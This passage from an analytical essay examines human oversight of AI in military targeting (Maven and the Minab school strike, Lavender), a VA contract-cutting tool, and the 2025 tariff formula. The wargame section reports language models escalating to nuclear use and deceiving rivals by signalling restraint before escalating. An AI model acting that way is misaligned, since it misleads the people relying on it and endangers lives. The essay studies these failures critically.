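Both calculations also assume the whole review happens on the day of the strikes. For the opening attack on Iran, staff had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Over five days, the same 20 people would have 72 minutes per target. At about 340 targets a day, the average pace of the first 38 days, they would have 42 minutes for each.

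In 14 minutes, a reviewer can confirm the coordinates, read the database record and look at the latest picture. They probably don't have time to get older pictures from another office, search Iranian websites for the address and wait for an answer from someone who knows the town, though these checks are the most likely to reveal that the record is out of date.

A second reader may not help if each reader then has half as long. Suppose that a reader with 14 minutes misses an outdated record 40% of the time, and one with 7 minutes misses it 60% of the time. Two hurried readers working separately would both miss it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), hardly better than one unhurried reader. If they saw each other's conclusions, they could easily do worse. To benefit from a second reader, the military would need more reviewers or fewer targets.

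### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Most counts put the death toll between 150 and 175. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final count and that Iranian state media put it at 168. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

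The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, on land that once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school later had a playground, sports markings and its own website. American databases still listed the building as an IRGC facility.

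The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, using a tool not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected its entry.

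The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* follows the target through the approval process, based on what officials told Bloomberg about an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout. All five groups apparently relied on the same wrong record, so their agreement added little evidence that the site was military. A lawyer can judge whether attacking a naval facility would be lawful, but depends on others to establish whether the building is one.

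Central Command had a team to consider civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and the team did not review the Minab site. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each. The original ten, splitting the list, would have had about seven minutes for each target, which is still not long, but they could have picked out the buildings closest to homes and schools.

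There was also target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to UN investigators, the US relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the outdated record can't be the whole explanation, because the US also had recent intelligence that was wrong or misplaced. The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile.

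### What AI contributed

Former officials told Albergotti that people had compiled the target list and failed to update it, and that much of the early commentary was wrong to blame AI for the strike. An internet search would have found the school, and comparing new pictures with old ones would have revealed the wall. The officials think AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, since it can take in far more information than an analyst.

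So AI didn't create the false record, but relying on it may have helped the record go uncorrected. According to The Straits Times, Bloomberg found that the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated pictures. Some military personnel had expected Maven to flag inconsistent or out-of-date intelligence behind a target. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

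Both claims could be true. If Maven had no function for detecting old records but staff believed it did, the software worked as designed and staff still relied on it too much. That would be both automation bias and a failure of tool competence, which the training course might have prevented with one sentence saying that Maven does not check whether the database is up to date.

The public record still doesn't show whether Maven proposed this target, only ranked it, or displayed an entry from the old list. It also doesn't show what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they spent. Investigators could settle most of this with Maven's logs if the logs record such details, but they may not. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, writes that when asked about strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, the department said it could not determine whether AI had played a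 part.

As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation. Advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold it back until after the November elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

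These changes would probably have caught the Minab error, since the school had a website and the wall was visible from space. They will also create work, but the extra work seems worthwhile. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets have a wrong record, and that the new function catches 80% of those and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. It will produce about 104 flags, of which 4 are actual errors. If the 20 reviewers spend an hour on each flagged target, they will use 104 of their 240 working hours and have about nine minutes for each of the other targets.

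One wrong record would still go unflagged. Before the change, a careful reviewer had some reason to suspect every record. Now an unflagged target looks as if the software has cleared it, so the reviewer may spend less than the nine minutes on it. Someone would have to measure how many errors the function misses, and whoever trains reviewers would have to tell them.

Maven also can't correct the official database. If it flags an outdated entry and a reviewer drops the target, the entry stays wrong until someone updates it by hand, and another office may use it in the meantime. The analyst's 2019 note failed in much the same way.

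### Lavender and the limits of a procedure

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published claims by six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, based on patterns in data about them. Early in the war, they said, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, often checking only that the person was a man.

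According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. Checking each person's sex would catch very few of these mistakes, because most people wrongly marked as male militants are presumably men.

The Israeli army disputes this account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom soldiers may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine independently whether each person is a lawful target. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* similarly describes an analyst who assesses the output of Lavender and the Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, and passes it to a more senior officer for confirmation.

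The army's description of its procedure doesn't contradict the claim about 20 seconds. An analyst can examine a name and a senior officer can confirm it in under a minute, and the same steps could also take a day. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need to know how long the reviews took, what material the analysts opened and how many names they rejected. The army has not published such records, and the officers who spoke were anonymous. Their claims are specific and come from several people, so they deserve to be taken seriously, but six officers' accounts can't establish what happened in every unit.

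### Telling bad operators from bad data and bad orders

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant it had identified, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denies that it disregarded civilians and says that it assesses each strike individually.

If the claim is true, better operators would have prevented only a small part of the harm. Suppose there are 100 strikes on people whom Lavender marked, 10 of them by mistake, and each strike kills its target and 15 bystanders. Together, the strikes would kill 1,500 bystanders and 10 misidentified people. Perfect reviewers would cancel the 10 mistaken strikes and save 160 lives, but the other 90 strikes would still kill 1,350 bystanders, all within the permitted limit. These figures are not estimates of what happened in Gaza,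 but they show why it would be wrong to describe every civilian death as an AI error or a failure of oversight.

One way to separate the causes is to ask which change would have prevented the harm. If a competent person with the same data and orders would have stopped it, the operator failed. The Chinese ship incident seems to be such a case, assuming the analyst had access to the manifest. If the same people would have made the right decision with a correct record, the data failed. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have removed the Minab site from its list had anyone identified it as a school. If good operators with good data would still have carried out the strike, the cause is the order. Feldstein told a 2026 congressional hearing on military AI that once commanders have decided how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people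 set.

The causes of the Minab strike overlap. The record was wrong, but the order to prepare more than 1,000 targets in days left people less time to discover the error, and some of them may have trusted Maven to catch it. A better analyst might still have found the school. It is reasonable to call the strike a data failure, but a new database alone would not be enough. Separating the causes also matters for training, because a course for operators can't fix a disconnected database or make a general accept fewer civilian deaths.

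### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that people usually can't do what human oversight policies require of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, mostly for civilian decisions.

The oversight policies Green criticizes allow governments to use algorithms for serious decisions on the condition that a person can correct the mistakes. But experiments show that people are bad at telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, even with explanations, so the oversight is mostly nominal. Green thinks this is worse than having no such rule, because the promise of oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject, and leaves the person overseeing the algorithm to take the blame.

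He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its overseers can do what the policy expects of them. The public could then review both before the agency went ahead.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She is more hopeful about the remedy because armed forces can test equipment thoroughly, write detailed procedures and train their users far more than a company can train its customers. She adds that human control is sometimes a mistake. Under the flight manual, the pilot of an F/A-18 fighter taking off from an aircraft carrier must stay out of the loop while the computer sets the angle, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

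The F/A-18 example counts against a rule that people must always be in control, but it doesn't apply well to targeting. Engineers know the right angle for a catapult launch, and they can test launches thousands of times and see at once whether each one worked. Nobody has a similar test record for deciding whether an Iranian building is still a barracks.

A different reply is that approval involves more than spotting errors. War on the Rocks gives the hypothetical case of a commander responsible for scores of deaths who is hiding near an important cultural site and taking part in secret ceasefire talks. A strike would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. Whether to strike depends on how much the talks are worth, and someone accountable has to decide. Green's evidence doesn't cover this kind of judgment, which can't be checked against a known correct answer. It does suggest that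 the person making the judgment should not also have to guarantee, in the same few minutes, that the commander is really there.

The same article proposes that AI should help with oversight by arguing against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It concedes that software may already have determined which options the commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. An AI critic would also need different information, because one that used the same database as Maven would have had no basis for objecting to the strike in Minab.

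People can sometimes notice things that no database contains. The hearing at which Feldstein spoke opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Iraq in 2004, who encountered two young men firing a machine gun from a car. According to Military Times, he saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A commander approving an entry on a list usually can't see anyone's face, as Ellison could.

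People do catch some errors, so Green's claim that they cannot perform oversight is too strong if it means they never do. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating nearly half the time when an AI suggested a wrong one, and officers stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Green's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She wants tests under realistic time pressure that also check whether operators can interrupt the system.

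Central Command could run such a test in an exercise by hiding 40 civilian buildings with false military records among 1,000 targets and counting how many its reviewers reject. If they catch 10, human approval at that pace stops about a quarter of such errors. Central Command could then give the reviewers twice as long, or fresh pictures, and see which helps more. It would also have to count how many genuine targets they reject, or reviewers could pass by refusing everything. If the military has run a test like this, it has not published the results.

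### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders may also ask a language model how to respond to a rival, and a mistake could start or widen a war. Researchers have tried to learn how models behave in such situations by having them play out simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some runs began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

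All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they often built up their weapons even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4, unavailable to ordinary users, that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its output justified one nuclear strike, in effect, on the grounds that the weapons were available and so should be used. The study had no human players, so it provides no evidence on whether people would have been calmer.

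*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, who played a crisis between the United States and China in teams, with those of language models simulating the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. Their choices also depended on whether the model decided directly or first wrote out a discussion between the imagined players. Those discussions were oddly harmonious, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A leader who used a model to rehearse a meeting with real advisers might therefore hear much less disagreement than in the meeting itself.

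Both studies used models that are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Chance events sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

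At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games Payne ran. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. They also deceived each other by signalling restraint before escalating.

The 95% does not estimate the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne ran only 21 games, all designed as nuclear crises in which both leaders had a great deal to lose, and the models may have treated them as games to win. He also had no human players in the same scenarios. For anyone choosing a tool, his most useful finding may be that GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in open-ended games, but became far more aggressive, and usually won, when it knew that time would run out. A ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have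 considered it a cautious adviser.

In all three studies the models made the decisions themselves. None shows what happens when a person asks a model for advice and then decides, which is how governments say they intend to use AI. A leader might discount an aggressive recommendation, or use it to win an argument with more cautious colleagues. To find out, researchers could give some teams of experts an AI adviser that leans towards escalation, give others one that leans towards restraint, and leave the rest without AI. Comparing the teams' decisions would show how much the advice influenced them.

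### Petrov and the 2024 nuclear statement

Keating suggests that people who insist on human control of nuclear weapons presumably have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov had minutes to decide, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alert.

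Petrov later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was an engineer by training, and thought a career soldier might have just passed the warning on. He had domain competence, tool competence and the authority to call the alarm false. Ground radar also gave him a second source of evidence, which the people reviewing the Minab target seem to have lacked.

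Petrov was an operator whose job was to read the machine's output and decide what to tell his superiors, not to order a launch. If he had reported an attack, they would have received a warning from a trained officer, and they would have had less time to question it and less knowledge of the satellites than he did. They might still have held back, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. But his example supports having a qualified person read the output first at least as much as it supports requiring a leader's final approval.

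In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was not legally binding and included no means of verification. It was still useful because it made it harder for either government to defend handing a launch decision to software.

The statement covers only that decision, though, and not conventional operations such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, which could have brought the same two countries into conflict. It also doesn't specify what a leader must know before deciding, how much time they need, or whether anyone has to tell them that a warning came from AI. A government could replace Petrov with a language model that reads the satellite data and writes a confident report of an attack. If a president read the report and ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, as the statement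 requires.

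## Economic policy and public spending

People also made the final decisions when the US government cancelled Department of Veterans Affairs contracts and imposed worldwide tariffs in 2025. A language model helped pick out contracts to cut. Many people suspected that a chatbot had designed the tariffs, but nobody has shown this.

### A contract tool written in a day

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and has about 76,000 contracts with outside companies. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started at the VA on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. ProPublica (2025) obtained his code and interviewed him. He had nearly 15 years of experience in software and business, but none in health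 care or government and no formal training in AI. He used AI to help write the first version of his tool, which he finished on his second day.

Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. At half an hour each, the job would take 45,000 hours, which is about 256 people working full time for 22 days. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees and could probably have found that many reviewers, though a complicated contract would need more than half an hour. POGO, a group that monitors federal spending, considers it unreasonable to use keyword searches over a few weeks to decide which contracts to end. The deadline was set before the tool was built, so a better engineer would have faced it too.

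### What the model read

The tool used an OpenAI language model in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. The second decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, which usually contain little more than a summary. Other OpenAI models could take in more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. Even an older model can read a long document in several pieces, so someone more competent with AI tools might have got around the limit.

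In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica explained in a separate analysis of the prompts that the model sometimes received an outdated version of a contract and sometimes picked out an irrelevant number. The correct values were available in a public database. Even someone who knew nothing about hospitals could find it odd that 1,100 contracts had the same price, or that together they would come to $37.4 billion. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

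The second pass required knowledge of what a hospital needs. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or explain which contracts federal law requires. The model marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also marked a core part of the VA's purchasing system as munchable. It flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze and planned to cut around 80,000 jobs.

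One flagged contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, the overhead hoists that staff use to move patients. The first pass filled every field with "not found". The model then treated the contract as administrative support and marked it as "munchable" because it had no evidence of direct clinical care. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices that need regular inspection. ProPublica doesn't report that the VA cancelled this contract, but a frail patient could die if a neglected lift dropped them.

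The tool treated missing information as a reason to cancel. Lavingia could have prevented this mistake by adding a third label, "cannot tell", and sending contracts with that label to a person.

DOGE staff did look at the results and revise the instructions, but ProPublica found that all the clarifications about past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Revising a prompt only to flag more contracts, without counting those flagged wrongly, can increase false alarms without anyone noticing. Staff could have counted these errors in a sample by spending an afternoon reading 50 flagged contracts in full with a hospital manager.

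### Whether others vetted the list

Lavingia has never claimed that the tool was reliable. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica, comparing that to following a map app into a lake. He said he put the "munchable" contracts at the top of a list, gave it to VA employees, and left the decisions to others. The VA says its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed every contract before ending it.

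The published counts give some support to this defence, although they measure different things:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 875 | Contracts the VA planned to cancel in February 2025 |
| 585 | Contracts the VA said on 3 March 2025 that it would cancel |
| More than 2,000 | Contracts Lavingia's tool flagged, starting in mid-March |
| At least 24 | Flagged contracts that ProPublica found the VA had cancelled by June 2025 |
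| 655 | Cancelled contracts that Democratic Senate staff had found by June 2025 |
| 435 | Contract actions the inspector general confirmed in 2026 that the VA had ended |

The VA cut its first list of contracts to cancel from about 875 to 585 after news reports that many of them provided critical services, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* adds that the department had by then reviewed almost 2,000 contracts. This happened two weeks before Lavingia wrote his tool, so the tool cannot be blamed for those 585 decisions.

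ProPublica matched two dozen cancelled contracts to the tool's list, about 1% of it. They included contracts for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA might have cancelled some of them anyway. More cancellations may have followed, but people evidently didn't cancel everything on the list.

The reviewers may not have had enough time to do the job well. The VA's inspector general published a review of the cancellations in September 2026. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that on 21 February 2025, officials received orders to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. Fifty people sharing the work would have had about half an hour for each action. Some offices missed the deadline, and four days later VA advisers and DOGE representatives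 ordered the cancellations anyway. The number of proposed cancellations fell as the reviews continued, which suggests that reviewers were catching mistakes and that the order came too early.

Around the same time, staff who wanted to keep a contract had to justify it in 255 characters or fewer. That is enough space to explain that patients fall when nobody inspects the lifts, but hardly enough to explain how a purchasing system keeps a hospital supplied. These conditions also predate the tool, and later reviewers may have had more time.

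Heckman (2026), in *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, notes that the VA generally followed the rules for ending contracts. Those rules cover how an agency ends a contract, so an official can follow them and still end one that a hospital needs. The inspector general found that the VA had ended and later reinstated 100 of the 2,210 contract actions in the review. One of the 100 paid for audits of invoices from the companies that conduct disability exams, and the VA took about six months to reinstate it.

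Two senators had asked the inspector general to examine the use of AI, in a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025). Military Times reports no finding about the tool. The most serious errors it describes are of the same kind as those Lavingia's model made, but they apparently had another source. In May 2025 the VA told Congress that it had ended contracts worth $120.9 billion, but the 435 confirmed terminations were worth about $1.1 billion in total. One contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. Officials blamed a dashboard that miscalculated values and employees who didn't know contracting terms.

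### What is known about harm to patients

The senators' staff concluded that most of the contracts they had found were for services to veterans or critical operations, including cancer registries, nursing home care and boiler maintenance. In another report, ProPublica describes emails in which hospital staff warned about losing the registries, which record how patients' cancers are treated. The inspector general's figures look less alarming, since 375 of the 435 terminated actions were for consulting. Both descriptions may be fair, because the senators' staff and the inspector general started from different lists, and "consulting" can include helping a hospital pass a safety inspection.

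The VA's own lists exaggerated the danger as well as the savings. Its July 2025 report to Congress included 974 supply contracts, some for prosthetics and surgical implants, and 151 health care contracts that the VA hadn't ended.

The most specific claim of harm comes from Benjamin Ambrose, whose job was to fix errors between VA computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He told lawmakers that nobody was left to do this work after his contract ended, ProPublica reports. He had an interest in the contract, but the number of unresolved errors would make his claim easy to check. The VA says the contract cancellations did not harm care or benefits. Neither ProPublica nor Military Times identifies a patient who was injured or died because of a cancellation, but this is weak evidence of safety because such deaths would be hard to find.

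### The tariff formula, worked through for Indonesia

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, or taxes on imports, of between 10% and 50% on nearly every country. He described each rate as half of what that country charged the United States through tariffs and other trade barriers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (2025), the journalist James Surowiecki worked out that same evening that the figures came from a much simpler calculation.

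The Office of the US Trade Representative published the formula, which RegFollower reproduces:

Δ*τ* = (*x* − *m*) ÷ (*ε* × *φ* × *m*)

Here *m* is US imports from a country and *x* is US exports to it. The pass-through, *φ*, is how much import prices rise for each percentage point of tariff. The elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage change in imports when their price rises by 1%. It is negative because people buy less when prices rise. The office set *φ* at 0.25 and the size of *ε* at 4.

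The product of 4 and 0.25 is 1, so each percentage point of tariff should cut imports by 1%. The United States imported $28 billion from Indonesia and had a $17.9 billion trade deficit with it. To remove the deficit, imports would have to fall by $17.9 billion, or 64%, so the formula gives a tariff of 64%. The White House halved this and announced 32%. If the result for a country was below 10%, or the United States had no deficit with it, the rate was 10%.

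Even if every input is right, 64% is the US tariff that would balance trade with Indonesia, but the White House presented it as the tariff Indonesia charges the United States. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, noticed that officials seemed to be using one formula to calculate both. An economist wouldn't normally confuse the two, because a country can sell more to the United States than it buys for many reasons besides tariffs, such as American demand for coffee, which grows poorly in most of the United States.

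### A wrong input

Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, show in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that the formula also contains a mistake. The 0.25 measures how tariffs affect prices in shops, but the formula needs their effect on the prices importers pay. In the research that the Trade Representative cited, Alberto Cavallo and colleagues put that effect at 0.945.

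Suppose an importer buys a shirt for $10 and a shop sells it for $40. A 10% tariff adds about $1 to the importer's cost. That raises the import price by about 10% but the shop price by only 2.5%, if the shop passes on exactly the extra dollar. Someone who combines the smaller rise with an elasticity meant for import prices will conclude that tariffs barely reduce imports and so must be very high.

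With 0.945, the calculated tariffs fall to about a quarter of their size. Lesotho's rate drops from 50% to 13.2%, no country's rate exceeds 14%, and most end up at the 10% minimum. Confino (2025) reports in *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations* that Cavallo agreed the figure should be close to 1. The White House replied that retail prices were appropriate because consumers respond to them. That answer is weak because the Trade Representative's document defines the elasticity of 4 by import prices, not retail prices.

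"Fourfold" still depends on the 4 being right. The same document, which Astrid also reproduces, mentions recent evidence that the elasticity is near 2 in the long run. Indonesia's rate changes a lot with the choice:

| Elasticity | Pass-through | Tariff to balance trade | Rate after halving and the 10% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 (as announced) | 64% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 34% | 17% |
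| 2 | 0.25 | 128% | 64% |

If the elasticity is 2 and the pass-through is 0.945, the announced rate was about twice the corrected rate, instead of three or four times. The National Taxpayers Union lists other choices that affect the result, such as averaging several years of trade or leaving out goods exempt from the tariffs. Corinth and Veuger don't recommend their corrected rates either, because they think the formula has no basis in economic theory or trade law.

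### Did a chatbot write it?

Within days people found that chatbots could produce a formula similar to Trump's. The Verge, a technology site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would remove bilateral deficits. Dawn's *Trump’s new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT’s* (2025) reports that all four made the same basic suggestion, and that Grok and Claude also proposed halving the result. The Verge said it didn't know whether Trump's team had used AI.

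Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick flatly denied on television that officials had used a chatbot to calculate the tariffs. He had already credited the calculation to the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House's economists, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). No draft, chat log or witness account contradicting him has become public. The Washington Examiner opinion piece is mostly written as if officials had used a chatbot.

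A match between the formula and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that officials used a chatbot, because dividing the deficit by imports is about the first thing anyone would try if told to produce a tariff for every country quickly. For example, a reader might start with a 30% chance that officials asked a chatbot, and think they would end up with this formula 80% of the time if they did and 40% of the time if they didn't. Seeing the match should then raise the reader's estimate only to 46% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4)).

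The tests were also weaker than they looked. People wrote their questions after the announcement, when they knew what answer they were hoping for, and could include words like "easy" and "even playing field". Some of the answers didn't really match. The Washington Examiner calls Claude's reply similar, but the reply it quotes divides the deficit by total trade in both directions, which would give Indonesia 47% instead of 64%. It would be more convincing to ask chatbots for a formula with elasticities and see whether they independently made the same mistake with retail prices.

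The chatbots added warnings of varying seriousness to their answers. Gemini gave a page of reasons why the approach could backfire. If an official did copy a formula from a chat window, the warnings were not copied with it, much as the provenance of the Chinese ship report was lost.

If Lutnick is right, economists made the error without AI. Confino cites a Washington Post report that Trump personally insisted on this formula. Derek Scissors, another economist at the American Enterprise Institute, believes officials manipulated the calculation to get the high tariffs Trump wanted. If so, greater competence in economics or with AI tools would have changed little, because the error came from Trump's order.

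### What became of the tariffs

Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days on 9 April, a week after announcing them. The US Trade Representative's office lists the many orders that followed. Their titles refer to retaliation, negotiations and trade deals, and none mentions correcting the formula. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The same day, Trump signed an order called "Ending Certain Tariff Actions" and imposed a temporary import surcharge under a different law.

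Nobody has published a credible count of deaths from the tariffs, and there may have been none. Tariffs would most likely cause deaths by reducing people's incomes. In Lesotho, a poor country that sells clothes to the United States, a garment worker who loses her job may be unable to pay for transport to a clinic. She would have no way of knowing whether she lost her job because of the tariff, because of the uncertainty about it, or because her employer was going to close the factory anyway.

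### How economic errors differ from military ones

The Minab strike was in the news within hours, and investigators could compare the building with the database. Economic errors can stay hidden or uncorrected much longer. In April 2025 DOGE claimed to have saved $1.76 billion by ending a computer services contract for military hospitals. Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) reports that 16 months later, congressional auditors found that nobody had ended the contract. The claim was still on DOGE's website. This error probably hurt no patients, since the hospitals kept their computer services, and AI isn't known to have played a part.

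Deaths are even harder to detect. If 3% of 500,000 elderly patients die in a normal year, the expected number of deaths is 15,000, and chance alone typically moves the total by about 120. If a cancelled contract caused 50 extra deaths a year in this group, they would be too few to stand out from that variation, and no doctor could tell which 50 they were.

Researchers could do better by comparing hospitals that lost a contract with similar hospitals that kept theirs, but they would need to know which hospitals had lost one. The VA had ended only 366 of the 1,664 contract actions on its July 2025 list. A study that relied on this list would treat many unaffected hospitals as affected, so a real effect might look about a fifth of its true size. AI can add to the problem if nobody records where it was used. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight,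 watchdog finds*, the inspector general found in a separate report that the VA had given clinicians chatbots without a way to identify the records produced with them, so nobody could check those records later for safety problems. The VA accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

In economics, specialists also disagree much more about the right answer. The building in Minab was a school regardless of anyone's view of the war, but economists can't agree whether the elasticity of imports is 2 or 4, and some would reject the question. LAist carries a more sympathetic explanation of the tariff formula, which accepts that tariffs raise prices and reduce imports but criticizes the formula for treating bananas and cars alike. Even a reviewer who is an excellent economist can therefore fail to show that a tariff recommendation is wrong.

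This disagreement is no reason to excuse errors that anyone can check. Whether a contract is worth $35,000 or $34 million is a question of fact, and so is whether 0.25 came from a study of shop prices. Reviewers could settle such questions before arguing about the policy.

There is usually time to check economic decisions and often a chance to reverse them. Officials could publish a tariff formula two weeks before using it, which a commander can't do with a target list. Corinth and Veuger used public documents to find the wrong input within two days of the announcement. The VA could reinstate 100 contract actions, though this doesn't help anyone who needed the service in the months between.

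### How treasuries and central banks check calculations

Finance ministries and central banks had rules for checking models long before chatbots. In 2012 the British government had to scrap the award of a major rail franchise because of errors in its financial modelling. The Treasury then reviewed how departments check their models, and in 2015 issued guidance called the Aqua Book. The Aqua Book distinguishes the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who carries it out, and an assurer who checks that it is fit for purpose. Under this guidance, the amount of checking should depend on how much is at stake.

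The US Federal Reserve and another regulator took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance to banks. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who didn't build a model examine its assumptions and limits. They said this requires competence, the right incentives and enough influence to get the model changed. These requirements are close to the competence and authority that make an operator qualified, with incentives added.

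Both documents could easily be applied to Lavingia's tool, although neither was written for generative AI and the Federal Reserve's guidance was for banks, not for its own interest-rate decisions. Lavingia was the analyst, VA and DOGE leaders commissioned the work, and the assurer could have been a hospital manager with the power to hold back the list. The manager would have needed a few days to check a sample of full contracts, and the timetable was too short for that.

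An assurer reviewing the tariffs could have emailed Cavallo to ask whether 0.25 was the right number. A president who wanted high tariffs might have ignored the reply, but he would have known before 2 April that his government's source disagreed with the calculation.

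## Should use be restricted to qualified people?

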